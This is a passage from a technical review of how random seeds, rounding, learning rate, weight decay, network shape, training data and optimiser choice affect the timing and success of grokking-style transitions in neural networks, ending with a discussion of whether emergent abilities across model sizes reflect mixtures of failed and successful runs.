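If the default image transformer had the same chance of transitioning at every epoch, its successful runs should transition before epoch 150 on average, whatever that chance was. This is because early transitions would be at least as common as late ones, and transitions after epoch 300 would not count. The actual average was epoch 207. With a constant chance, seven runs would average that late at most about 4% of the time, or slightly more if the chance applies only once the network reaches the plateau.

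The 3,000-epoch runs provide the strongest evidence that networks get closer to the transition during the plateau. If 4 in 36 runs succeed in 300 epochs and the chance of success stays constant, the expected share after 3,000 epochs is 1 − (32/36)¹⁰, or 69%, and all 36 would succeed only about twice in a million times. Four successes are too few to fix the starting rate, but even if the true rate at 300 epochs were 25%, all 36 would succeed only about one time in eight. A stretched learning-rate schedule does not explain the difference, because it would give the longer run ten times as long at each learning rate, which the calculation already includes.

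Training could still approach a barrier slowly and then cross it, because a long, predictable phase before the crossing would also bring the coefficient of variation well below 100%. The values of 88% and 124% for the improved image transformers are compatible with a constant chance of crossing at each step, but also with the saddle model, if a few slow runs fell in the long tail of its distribution.

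The selector task does not entirely fit the simplest version of the saddle account. For K = 20, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.003 made the average wait about five times as long and its standard deviation about six times as large, although the exact factors are unreliable with three seeds per setting. If the higher learning rate had only kept the network closer to the saddle, the standard deviation should not have changed, so the growth rate λ must have fallen too.

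### Starting weights and the order of examples

The best data on the shape of the distribution come from sparse parity. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* includes histograms of transition times over a million random trials. Their lack of early successes is equally strong evidence against a blind search and against a barrier crossed at a constant rate. The histograms also have long tails of late runs, as the saddle calculation predicts.

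Barak and colleagues also separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the random training examples. Runs that started from the same weights but trained on different examples had similar loss curves and transition times, while different starting weights led to very different times. In that task, the variation in timing comes mostly from the starting weights, as in the saddle calculation.

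Timing can vary even when every run starts from the same weights. Ootani started each run from the weights of a tiny language model already trained on text. The seeds changed only which additions were in the training set and their order. The latest transition still took more than twice as long to arrive as the earliest. Randomness during training can have the same effect as random starting weights, because when noise shifts a tiny overlap early in the plateau, the shift grows along with the overlap.

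### Rounding

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers store most numbers in neural networks with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The errors in training are usually far smaller than this, but they occur at every step.

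Splitting a long sum between several processor threads changes the order of addition, which can alter the rounding but not the intended calculation. Ootani used this to test how much rounding matters. For each of 300 seeds, Ootani trained the network on addition modulo 10 twice, once with one thread and once with four, keeping the starting weights, training examples and their order the same. A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on unseen pairs reached 70%.

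Using four threads instead of one changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Of these, 21 went from success to failure and 28 from failure to success. One seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to 0, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes hardly changed, from 74 to 81. If the number of threads had no overall effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 28 would occur 39% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.9.

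Ootani also used 16 threads and got results identical to those with four. In the one pair of runs whose final weights Ootani compared, every weight matched to the last bit. The training is therefore repeatable when the order of addition is the same, which rules out a hidden source of randomness in the program.

In a second comparison, Ootani ran the same 100 seeds on a CPU and a GPU, both at full 32-bit precision. This test used stronger weight decay, which made success much more common. 86 runs succeeded on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds had different outcomes on the two devices. The difference in success rates was 1 percentage point, with an interval of −7.8 to +9.8.

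In the thread comparison, where the success rates were 25% and 27%, about 115 of 300 outcomes would have differed if the seed had no influence. Only 49 did, so the seed still mattered a good deal. By the same calculation, about 25 of 100 outcomes would have differed in the device comparison, which is not clearly more than the actual 19. Of the 86 seeds that succeeded on the CPU, 88% also succeeded on the GPU, but so did 64% of those that failed on the CPU.

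Some of the flips may come from small changes in accuracy. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so if Ootani again used 80 for training, the test set has 20. One more correct answer then adds five percentage points, which can be enough to cross the threshold. But accuracy changed by 17 points on average between one thread and four, so borderline cases don't explain the whole effect. The number of flips also depends on the threshold. For thresholds from 60% to 80%, it ranged from 45 to 62 in the thread comparison and from 8 to 23 in the device comparison, without a detectable change in the overall success rate.

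Before Ootani ran paired comparisons using the same seeds, changing the thread count seemed to lower the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU seemed to lower it to 45%. Both effects disappeared in the paired comparisons. An experimenter who changes computers between two small sets of runs could easily mistake luck for a real difference.

All of this evidence comes from one tiny transformer that adds single digits. Rounding errors could average out in larger networks and so matter less, but Ootani leaves this question open.

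### Detours in training

Timing might differ between seeds because all runs follow the same route at different speeds, or because some take a longer route. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes that a series of measurements comes from a system that is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

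They trained each network with 40 seeds and calculated 14 statistics of its weights at regular intervals, such as their average size and variance. If z_t stands for these statistics at time t and s_t for the state, the model has two parts:

p(s_t | s_(t−1)), the probability of each next state

p(z_t | s_t = k), a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance for each state k

The fitted model assigns a state to every checkpoint, so each run can be described as a sequence of states from a small set. The researchers then used the share of a run's checkpoints in each state to predict, with linear regression, when the run would reach a chosen accuracy. They call a state a detour if some successful runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to succeed later.

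For addition modulo 113, using the transformer from Nanda and colleagues, the map had six states and several routes through them. The fastest of three example runs went straight from state 1 to state 3. Of the other two, one passed through state 2 and the other through states 5 and 2. Some runs took thousands of epochs longer than others. On the fast route, the weight norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations after state 1. On the slower routes, it first fell by too little (0.59) or too much (2.08). The map for sparse parity also forked near the start, where the norm fell in fast runs and rose in slow ones.

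The regression explained 98% of the variance in timing for addition and 96% for parity. These figures are high partly because a run that succeeds late necessarily spends more time in earlier states. Hu and colleagues say that they are not forecasting. The regression shows that slow runs differ internally from fast ones, but it doesn't show that the detour causes the delay.

Their changes to the networks are more informative. For addition, they cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256 and added layer normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network), which Nanda and colleagues had left out. The network then learned about 30 times as fast, and all 40 runs followed the same path. They did not test the two changes separately. The smaller batch alone is unlikely to explain this, since smaller batches slowed learning on the selector task, but the effect might be different for addition.

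They did the reverse with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The normal network followed a single path with all 40 seeds, and so did a simple network on handwritten digits. When they removed batch normalisation and residual connections, which both make training more stable, the runs no longer all followed the same path. Of the 40 runs, 29 took a route that averaged 3,530 steps (standard deviation 460). At some point, 12 runs took a slower route that averaged 7,260 steps (standard deviation 3,010). The counts add up to more than 40 because a run can take the slow route, return and then take the fast one.

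If runs follow two routes, their overall mean and standard deviation describe neither group well, which matters when comparing spreads. The same photographs produced regular timing with one network and irregular timing with another, so the task alone does not determine the spread.

Training runs can differ in how their weights change and still have similar timing. In five training runs of BERT, the loss fell at roughly the same rate, although the average weight at first rose in some runs and fell in others before ending at about the same value in all five.

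### Ordinary image classification

In standard image classification, the seed has very little effect on final accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. Across the 60,000 runs of 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

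Most of this small spread comes from the limited size of the test set. Each network gets some borderline images right by luck, and with 10,000 test images this luck does not quite average out. To separate luck from quality, Jordan calculated how much the accuracy would vary if the errors on different images were independent. If ε_i is the share of runs that get image i wrong, the variance would be:

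(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only about 0.03 points. A seed that did well on half of the test images did no better than average on the other half.

These figures are for final accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with spreads in transition time, but results from shorter training suggest how the two are related. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, nearly all of it from real differences between the networks. Some had learned more than others by then, and the differences largely disappeared with further training. In a task with a long plateau, the same kind of difference in speed can mean that one network has learned the task while another still performs at chance.

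In image classification, Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two runs differ in their individual predictions as much as two runs with different seeds, though this depends on the length of training. The networks get different images wrong, but about the same number. In Ootani's runs, a change of similar size could determine whether the network learned addition at all.

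Standard methods do not always protect against this. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in real quality between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose test-set accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds.

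## Which settings change the share of runs that make the transition?

The learning rate, weight decay, network shape, training data and optimiser can all affect the share of runs that make the transition, and some can move it from near 0% to near 100%. A setting can do this by making the transition possible or impossible, or only by shifting its timing so that it happens before or after the training budget runs out. These two effects are easy to confuse because both change the share of runs that make the transition within the budget.

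### Learning rate and warmup

Hoffmann and colleagues used the same nine learning-rate schedules for each version of their image transformer, with four seeds per schedule and 300 epochs per run. Each schedule started with a warmup, five epochs by default, during which the learning rate rose to its peak. The peaks ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001.

| Version | Successful runs out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Default | 4 |
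| Rescaled gradients | 5 |
| Warmup of 20 epochs | 14 |
| Temperature 1/3 | 20 |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 25 |
| NormSoftmax | 36 |

These totals combine good and bad schedules. Under its best schedule, the default network succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, so most of the other schedules must have produced no successes. The difference between versions is therefore much smaller when the schedule is tuned. With the best schedule for each, NormSoftmax, which divides attention scores by their own spread, succeeded in 10 runs and the default in 7. With the other schedules, NormSoftmax succeeded in 36 runs and the default in 4.

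If longer warmup made no difference, a gap as large as 14 against 4 would arise only about once in 80 times. But under the best schedule the result was 8 in 10 against 7 in 10, so longer warmup seems to help mainly when the rest of the schedule is poor. Hoffmann and colleagues write that more warmup made results worse on harder tasks. Their figures don't show this for the variant without fixed positions, where 20 epochs of warmup gave one success in four and the default gave none.

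All default runs succeeded when training lasted 3,000 epochs, so the schedules mostly changed how long the network took. In grokking, the learning rate also seems to affect speed more than success. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) covers 108 runs, with three seeds for each combination of six operations and six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01. Networks grokked sooner at higher learning rates, but the same operations grokked at every rate. Three seeds per combination are too few to detect a moderate change in the success rate.

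A higher learning rate is not always faster, however, since it lengthened the plateau in the selector task.

### Three results on weight decay

The findings on weight decay look contradictory. The third row comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, in which Anish Kataria trained networks without attention on modular arithmetic.

| Work | Success rate at each weight decay |
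|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 7 of 10 at 0.05; 5 of 10 at 0.5 |
| Ootani | 20% at 0; 27% at 0.01; 90% at 0.1; 0% at 1.0 |
| Kataria | Below 60% at 0.1; nearly 100% at 1.0 and 3.0 |

The first row shows no detectable effect. A gap of two or more runs would occur by chance alone about two times in three. If each failure counts as 300 epochs, the average times are 235 and 239 epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues at first saw a mild improvement with stronger decay, but it disappeared when they added seeds.

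Ootani describes the second row as ten seeds per setting, but ten seeds cannot give 27%. The figure matches the thread comparison, in which 81 of 300 runs with the same decay succeeded. The rise between 0.01 and 0.1 is well supported, because 86 of 100 separate runs at 0.1 succeeded. Whether the rate rises between 0 and 0.01 is uncertain, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

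The rows differ partly because the same weight decay can be strong in one experiment and weak in another. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Without any gradient, a weight would halve after about 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

Ootani's learning rate was 0.003, and each epoch took five steps, so the longest runs lasted 7,500 steps. A decay of 0.01 alone would take about 23,000 steps to halve a weight, three times the length of those runs, so the result looks like that of no decay, as expected. The halving time falls to 2,300 steps with a decay of 0.1, and to 230 steps, or 46 epochs, with a decay of 1.0. At 1.0, the networks' best accuracy on unseen pairs averaged 2%, compared with about 10% for guessing a digit. The decay apparently shrank the weights too fast for the networks to learn.

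*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) reports a sweep that shows how well the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, orders the results. The sweep covered eleven combinations of the two settings, with one seed each. In each run, a one-layer transformer was trained to add modulo 113 for up to 100,000 steps. A run counted as successful once it scored at least 95% on unseen pairs in five consecutive checks.

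| ηλ | Learning rate × decay | Steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.0003 × 0.1 | None |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 × 0.1 | None |
| 0.0003 | 0.0003 × 1.0 | None |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 × 0.1 | 49,500 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0003 × 3.0 | 25,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 × 1.0 | 52,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.1 | 62,900 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 × 3.0 | 8,200 |
| 0.003 | 0.003 × 1.0 | 8,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 × 1.0 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 × 3.0 | None |

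Results from a sweep with one seed can be unreliable. When Janati and colleagues repeated the fastest combination of settings with five seeds, three runs never held 95% accuracy, and all five ended near chance.

The product alone doesn't determine whether a network learns. Ootani's network failed at 0.003, where this one learned quickly, and nearly all of Kataria's networks grokked even at 0.09. How much decay a network tolerates must also depend on the network and the task. Ootani's network has only about a twentieth as many weights as the transformer in the table.

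Weight decay also plays a different role in each task. Ootani's failed runs often memorised their 80 training pairs, and penalising large weights helps a network that has memorised its data to generalise. The stuck image transformers had memorised nothing, so there was no memorised solution for weight decay to remove.

### Heads, depth and width

Hoffmann and colleagues tried nine shapes of image transformer with four seeds each. The default shape has seven layers and four attention heads of 64 dimensions each.

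| Change from the default | Successes | Average epoch of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 233 |
| 2 heads | 0 of 4 | – |
| 6 heads | 3 of 4 | 140 |
| 4 layers | 3 of 4 | 216 |
| 10 layers | 2 of 4 | 221 |
| 6 heads and 4 layers | 4 of 4 | 152 |
| 48 numbers per head | 1 of 4 | 137 |
| 96 numbers per head | 2 of 4 | 141 |
| MLP twice as wide | 1 of 4 | 162 |

The range from 0 of 4 to 4 of 4 is weak evidence that the shapes differ in their success rates. Together, the nine shapes succeeded in half of their 36 runs. If every shape had a true success rate of 50%, a table like this would still contain at least one 0 of 4 and at least one 4 of 4 about 18% of the time. The default succeeded in 2 of 4 runs here and 7 of 10 in the main experiment.

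Successes rose from 0 to 2 to 3 as the number of heads increased from two to four to six, which suggests that more heads may help, but each extra head also makes the network wider. Hoffmann and colleagues found no consistent effect of model scale. They also report that the best shape failed on the variant without fixed positions, but their table lists 0 of 0 runs for it, so it is unclear how many they trained.

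An in-context learning task gives better evidence that the number of attention heads matters. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained a single attention layer to predict y for a new x from ten example pairs in its input. Across ten seeds with one head, some runs made virtually no progress for a very long time before the loss dropped, whereas runs with two heads converged quickly and reliably.

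von Oswald and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the saddle model offers a possible reason. In that model, about 8% of runs are very late because they start with an unusually small overlap. If two heads have independent starting weights and either one can lead the way out, both have to be this unlucky, which happens less than 1% of the time. A second head would then mostly remove the slowest runs, and that is roughly what they saw.

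### How much of the table the network sees

The amount of training data has some of the largest recorded effects. Ootani trained the same tiny transformer on problems with four digits, such as (a·b + c·d) modulo 10. Coverage is the share of the 10,000 possible inputs that are in the training set.

| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
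| (a·b + c·d) modulo 9 | – | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 | – | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)·(c + d) modulo 10 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The network learned the modulo-10 sum of products almost perfectly with 40% coverage. With about 8% coverage, the same network failed to learn it in all ten runs, which made the task look too hard for it.

Ootani concludes that the threshold depends mainly on the modulus (the number of possible answers) and much less on the form of the calculation. A comparison with ten seeds for each combination of settings supports this. With 2,000 training examples, all 10 runs of each form succeeded modulo 8, but only 4 runs of one form and 3 of the other succeeded modulo 10. With 3,000 examples, the success rates were all 90% or 100%.

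The modulus affects the number of distinct problems as well as the number of answers. The inputs are always the digits 0 to 9, so modulo 8 the digits 0 and 8 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 9. That leaves 8⁴ = 4,096 distinct problems instead of 10,000, and a training set of 2,000 covers a larger share of them. Ootani's experiments don't separate the effect of this greater coverage from the effect of having fewer answers.

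One result on a smaller task, (a·b + c) modulo M, which has 1,000 inputs, fits neither idea. With 60% coverage, the network succeeded every time for M up to 8, half the time for M = 9 and 30% of the time for M = 10. But with 30% coverage, it failed in all 10 runs for M = 5 and succeeded in all 10 for M = 6. Modulo 5, every digit is equivalent to one other, and about 94% of all problems have an equivalent in the training set, but the network evidently did not learn which digits were equivalent. Ootani calls the effect of the modulus a regularity that holds at high coverage, which seems about right.

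Ootani also compared coverage with feedback on intermediate steps. One network trained on 160 four-digit problems, or 1.6% of the total, and never passed 70% accuracy. A second trained on the same problems but also had to output the two products and their sum, so it received feedback at each step. It also failed in all 10 runs. Ootani then split the 160 examples between two specialist networks, giving one 80 multiplications and the other 80 additions. Each specialist trained on 80% of its own small table, and together they solved the four-digit problems in all 10 runs with a decay of 0.1.

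Intermediate feedback therefore does not make up for data that are too sparse. However, the specialists succeed partly by memorising. One high-scoring addition network correctly answered 97% of the sums it had seen in training and 10% of those it had not.

### A power law for the waiting time

Kataria's networks allow a more quantitative estimate. They have two hidden layers and learn a table of modular additions or divisions. Kataria tried every combination of three widths, four training fractions, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and two tasks, 384 in all, with one seed each and a budget of 150,000 steps. Of these runs, 28 diverged and 297 grokked. The fit to the 297 is:

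T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the number of steps before accuracy on unseen pairs passes 95%, H is the width and D is the share of all pairs in the training set. Each exponent gives the effect of changing one setting while the others stay fixed:

- Doubling the data divides the wait by 2^2.04, or about 4.1. A run that took 20,000 steps with 30% of the pairs should take about 4,900 with 60%.
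- Doubling the weight decay divides it by about 1.6.
- Doubling the learning rate divides it by about 1.4.
- Doubling the width divides it by about 1.2. To halve the wait by width alone, the network would have to be 13 times as wide.

Doubling the data cut the number of steps by three quarters but total computation by only about half. Every update used the whole training set, so each step took about twice as much computation.

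More data had the opposite effect in the selector task, where the wait grew slightly faster than the dataset. This may be because extra pairs in modular addition are further examples of one rule, whereas each extra base string in the selector task comes with its own arbitrary answers, so the network has more to memorise.

Kataria tested the predictions by leaving out all runs at one level of a setting, such as one learning rate, and fitting the rest with an extended formula in which the effects of two settings can depend on each other. Depending on the setting, the median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one prediction in ten was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. When the predicted delay is 10,000 steps, the actual delay is therefore typically between about 6,500 and 15,000. This accuracy is useful because the delays in the sweep vary about a thousandfold, but the test covers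 only runs that grokked.

The extended formula has a positive coefficient for the interaction between data and learning rate. Raising either one shortens the wait, so the positive coefficient means that a higher learning rate helps less when there is more data, although Kataria writes that it helps more.

The power law also suggests that a sharp coverage threshold need not be a fixed property of a task. Suppose the wait is inversely proportional to the square of the coverage and varies by about 26% between seeds, as it does in Ootani's simple addition runs. Raising coverage by half, for instance from 20% to 30%, would then be enough to raise the success rate from about 5% to about 95%, and a longer training budget would lower the threshold. This is only a possibility, because nobody has fitted the law to Ootani's network, and runs that have settled into memorising might not follow the law.

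### Is there a boundary at a decay of 1.0?

Kataria proposes that grokking has a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which generalisation is "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration", but the counts from the same sweep contradict this.

Half of the 384 settings, 192, have a decay of 1.0 or 3.0. Even if all of those runs grokked, at least 105 runs with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 did too. According to Kataria, the runs that diverged had low decay. If all 28 of them had a decay below 1.0, then 164 runs below 1.0 finished, and at least 64% of those grokked. Kataria also ran ten settings with five seeds each. Six of those settings have a decay below 1.0, and all 30 of their runs grokked. Kataria chose the ten settings to cover the range of waiting times, so they don't give a fair estimate of the success rate, but they show that low decay doesn't prevent grokking.

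The success rate is still lower at low decay, and the power law predicts waits too short for the step budget to explain this. One of the repeated settings, with 30% of the data and a decay of 0.3, took 11,060 steps on average. Scaling from there to the slowest combination in the sweep gives about 47,000 steps, well within the budget of 150,000. Either some runs at low decay get stuck, or the law underestimates their waits because Kataria fitted it only to runs that finished in time. Kataria's survival model includes the unfinished runs, but it can't be used to determine whether they would ever have grokked.

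Other sweeps found the boundary at very different strengths of weight decay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested five strengths from 0 to 2 with four seeds each, and only the runs at 1 and 2 grokked, which agrees with Kataria. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that, in a sweep of 210 runs, small transformers almost never grokked below 0.0158 but did so 90% to 100% of the time between 0.1 and 2.0. Within that range, the wait before grokking fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a decay of 10, all the attention heads collapsed to the same pattern.

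*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) shows how the number of training steps can affect the lowest weight decay at which networks appear to grok. Without weight decay, transformers that learned several tasks at once did not grok. With a decay of 0.1, they took about 98,000 steps for two tasks and 152,000 for three. With 0.2 to 0.3, they took about 28,000 to 45,000. Stopping at 50,000 steps would therefore have put the minimum between 0.1 and 0.2, while stopping at 200,000 would have put it below 0.1. Too little decay seems to make grokking slow and unreliable in these tasks, with the threshold depending on the network, the learning rate and the length of training.

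### AdamW, Muon and plain gradient descent

Nearly all the results so far come from AdamW. Changing the optimiser can prevent learning, as *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* found with addition modulo 97. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, AdamW grokked with all three seeds, but plain stochastic gradient descent never exceeded 1.9% accuracy on its training pairs in 20,000 steps. The paper attributes this to gradients that were too small to compete with the decay, whereas AdamW rescales them. The comparison used only one combination of settings, which was very unfavourable for plain gradient descent, so it is weak evidence of what a tuned version could do.

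The comparison with Muon, the optimiser behind the polar updates in Kumar's theorem, has attracted the most interest. Muon makes the different directions of its averaged gradient nearly equal in strength, which researchers call orthogonalising the update. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reported that networks grokked after 103 epochs on average with Muon and 153 with AdamW, averaged over several tasks and three kinds of softmax. The paper gives neither the number of seeds nor the share of runs that failed, so it shows a difference in speed but not whether Muon changes the success rate.

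Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, ran a more careful comparison on a one-layer transformer. Besides the step at which a run first reached 95%, Wang recorded the step after which it stayed there until the end of training. With eight seeds on addition modulo 97, the averages were:

| Optimiser | First reached 95% | Stayed above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 steps | 4,932 |
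| Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Muon with rougher orthogonalisation, no scaling | 1,395 | 3,800 |

The third version was the fastest to first reach 95% accuracy, but it took many more steps than ordinary Muon to stay there, because six of its eight runs later lost accuracy, some falling as low as 23%. The ranking of AdamW and Muon can also depend on which of these two measures is used. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW first reached 95% slightly sooner than Muon (838 steps against 881) but needed more steps before it stayed there (7,769 against 6,631).

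Muon orthogonalises each update and also multiplies it by a factor that depends on the shape of the weight matrix. Wang removed each step separately and found that orthogonalisation accounts for the speed. Muon was as fast as before without the scaling factor, but without orthogonalisation it was no faster than AdamW, and at a learning rate of 0.0003 only one run in four grokked.

Muon's advantage does not hold for every task. On subtraction, Muon grokked in 4 of 5 runs after an average of 8,925 steps, and AdamW in 5 of 5 after 5,850. Without the scaling factor, Muon grokked in all 5 runs, after an average of 6,230 steps. In these small comparisons, AdamW and standard Muon never differ by more than one successful run, so Wang's evidence is more about speed and stability than about whether a network groks.

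Janati and colleagues report a larger gap in success. All nine of their Muon settings grokked, compared with seven of the eleven AdamW settings in the earlier table. But three of the four AdamW failures had very little effective weight decay and the fourth had the most, so the count partly reflects how widely they searched. With one chosen setting for each optimiser and five seeds, the median was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW.

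Grokking time varied much more across seeds with AdamW than with Muon. The five Muon runs all grokked between steps 5,300 and 5,400, and the AdamW runs between 4,000 and 11,700. With a budget of 6,000 steps, all of the Muon runs but only some of the AdamW runs would have succeeded, although every run succeeded within the actual budget. With only 20% of the pairs used for training, Muon grokked after 15,100 steps and AdamW did not grok within 100,000, but this compares just one run of each.

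All nine Muon settings later lost accuracy, as did four of the seven successful AdamW settings. Janati and colleagues traced much of this to rounding errors in the loss when it is almost zero. With the ordinary loss calculation, all five runs they tested collapsed on training and test data together by step 100,000, but none did when they switched to a more precise calculation at step 6,000, shortly after grokking. In a version of the network with an extra normalisation step, all four new runs collapsed despite the more precise calculation.

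In very deep networks, the choice of optimiser may determine whether a run groks at all. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) trained a 24-layer transformer on a grokking task, and no run with plain Muon grokked. Rotating the query and key weights of an attention head together leaves the network's output unchanged. Shirodkar modified Muon to account for these rotations, and 10 of 11 seeds then grokked. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 62% to 98%.

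## Do jumps between model sizes come from a mixture of failed and successful runs?

The share of successful runs may depend on a network's size as well as on its settings. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they see one success or failure and can't estimate the success rate. A gradual rise in that rate with size could then look like an ability that only large models have. Researchers raised this possibility late in a long debate about whether such abilities really appear suddenly.

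### The argument over scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion weights, and LaMDA models until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the size at which an ability appears.

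Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score creates the jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, and the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p):

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
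|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 60% adds only 5 points to the all-or-nothing score, but raising it from 90% to 100% adds 41. If per-digit accuracy rises steadily with model size, the all-or-nothing score therefore stays low for several sizes and then climbs steeply.

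Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they asked more questions, even the smallest models got some answers completely right, so these models had earlier scored zero partly because the tests had too few questions.

They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. This isn't enough to conclude that the scores cause the jumps, because if most of the tests use those two scores, most jumps would appear under them anyway.

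The replies mostly criticise the smoother scores. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that this score can improve without any gain in ability. If the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average error of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% has an error of 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

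Counting wrong tokens has a similar weakness. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, this count was only weakly related to whether models found the word. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, stays discontinuous whichever score one uses.

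Schaeffer and colleagues show convincingly, with an arithmetic example, that an all-or-nothing score can produce a jump from smooth progress, but not every jump may arise this way. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss improved on six tasks while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not tell from this at what model size accuracy would rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

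### Hundreds of networks of each size

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the spread of results among models of the same size, which neither side had measured. They revised the study in 2026 under the title *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

In their main task, networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this easier, each digit came with a label for its position, and the network gave the last digit of the answer first so that it could carry in the usual order. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

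Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 200 seeds at each size. They varied the number of attention heads from 1 to 12 in six-layer networks, and the number of layers from 1 to 12 in eight-head networks. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster at very low accuracy and another at very high accuracy. As size increased, the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

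A mixture of failed and successful runs can produce a jump between model sizes. Suppose that at both sizes successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, but the larger network raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 36% to 54%, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a study with one run per size will tend to report something close to the most common result. With these success rates, it would not always do so. One run at each size would show the smaller model failing and the larger one succeeding 36% of the time, no change 48% of the time, and the smaller model succeeding and the larger one failing 16% of the time. A mixture of failed and successful runs therefore predicts that larger models will sometimes do worse than smaller ones, whereas a smooth improvement hidden by the score does not predict this.

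They saw this variety in a second task, in which networks had to count from one number to another. They trained networks of each size with 250 seeds on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. Some seeds gave a curve with a sharp jump between sizes and others gave an almost straight line. The seed doesn't explain a curve's shape, because networks of different sizes get unrelated starting weights from the same seed, which makes each curve a series of independent draws.

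In the counting task, widening the network made success less likely over part of the range, so average accuracy fell and then recovered. Among runs above 50% accuracy, the average kept improving as the network widened. The average over all runs would, on its own, have hidden the fact that larger networks did better when they succeeded.

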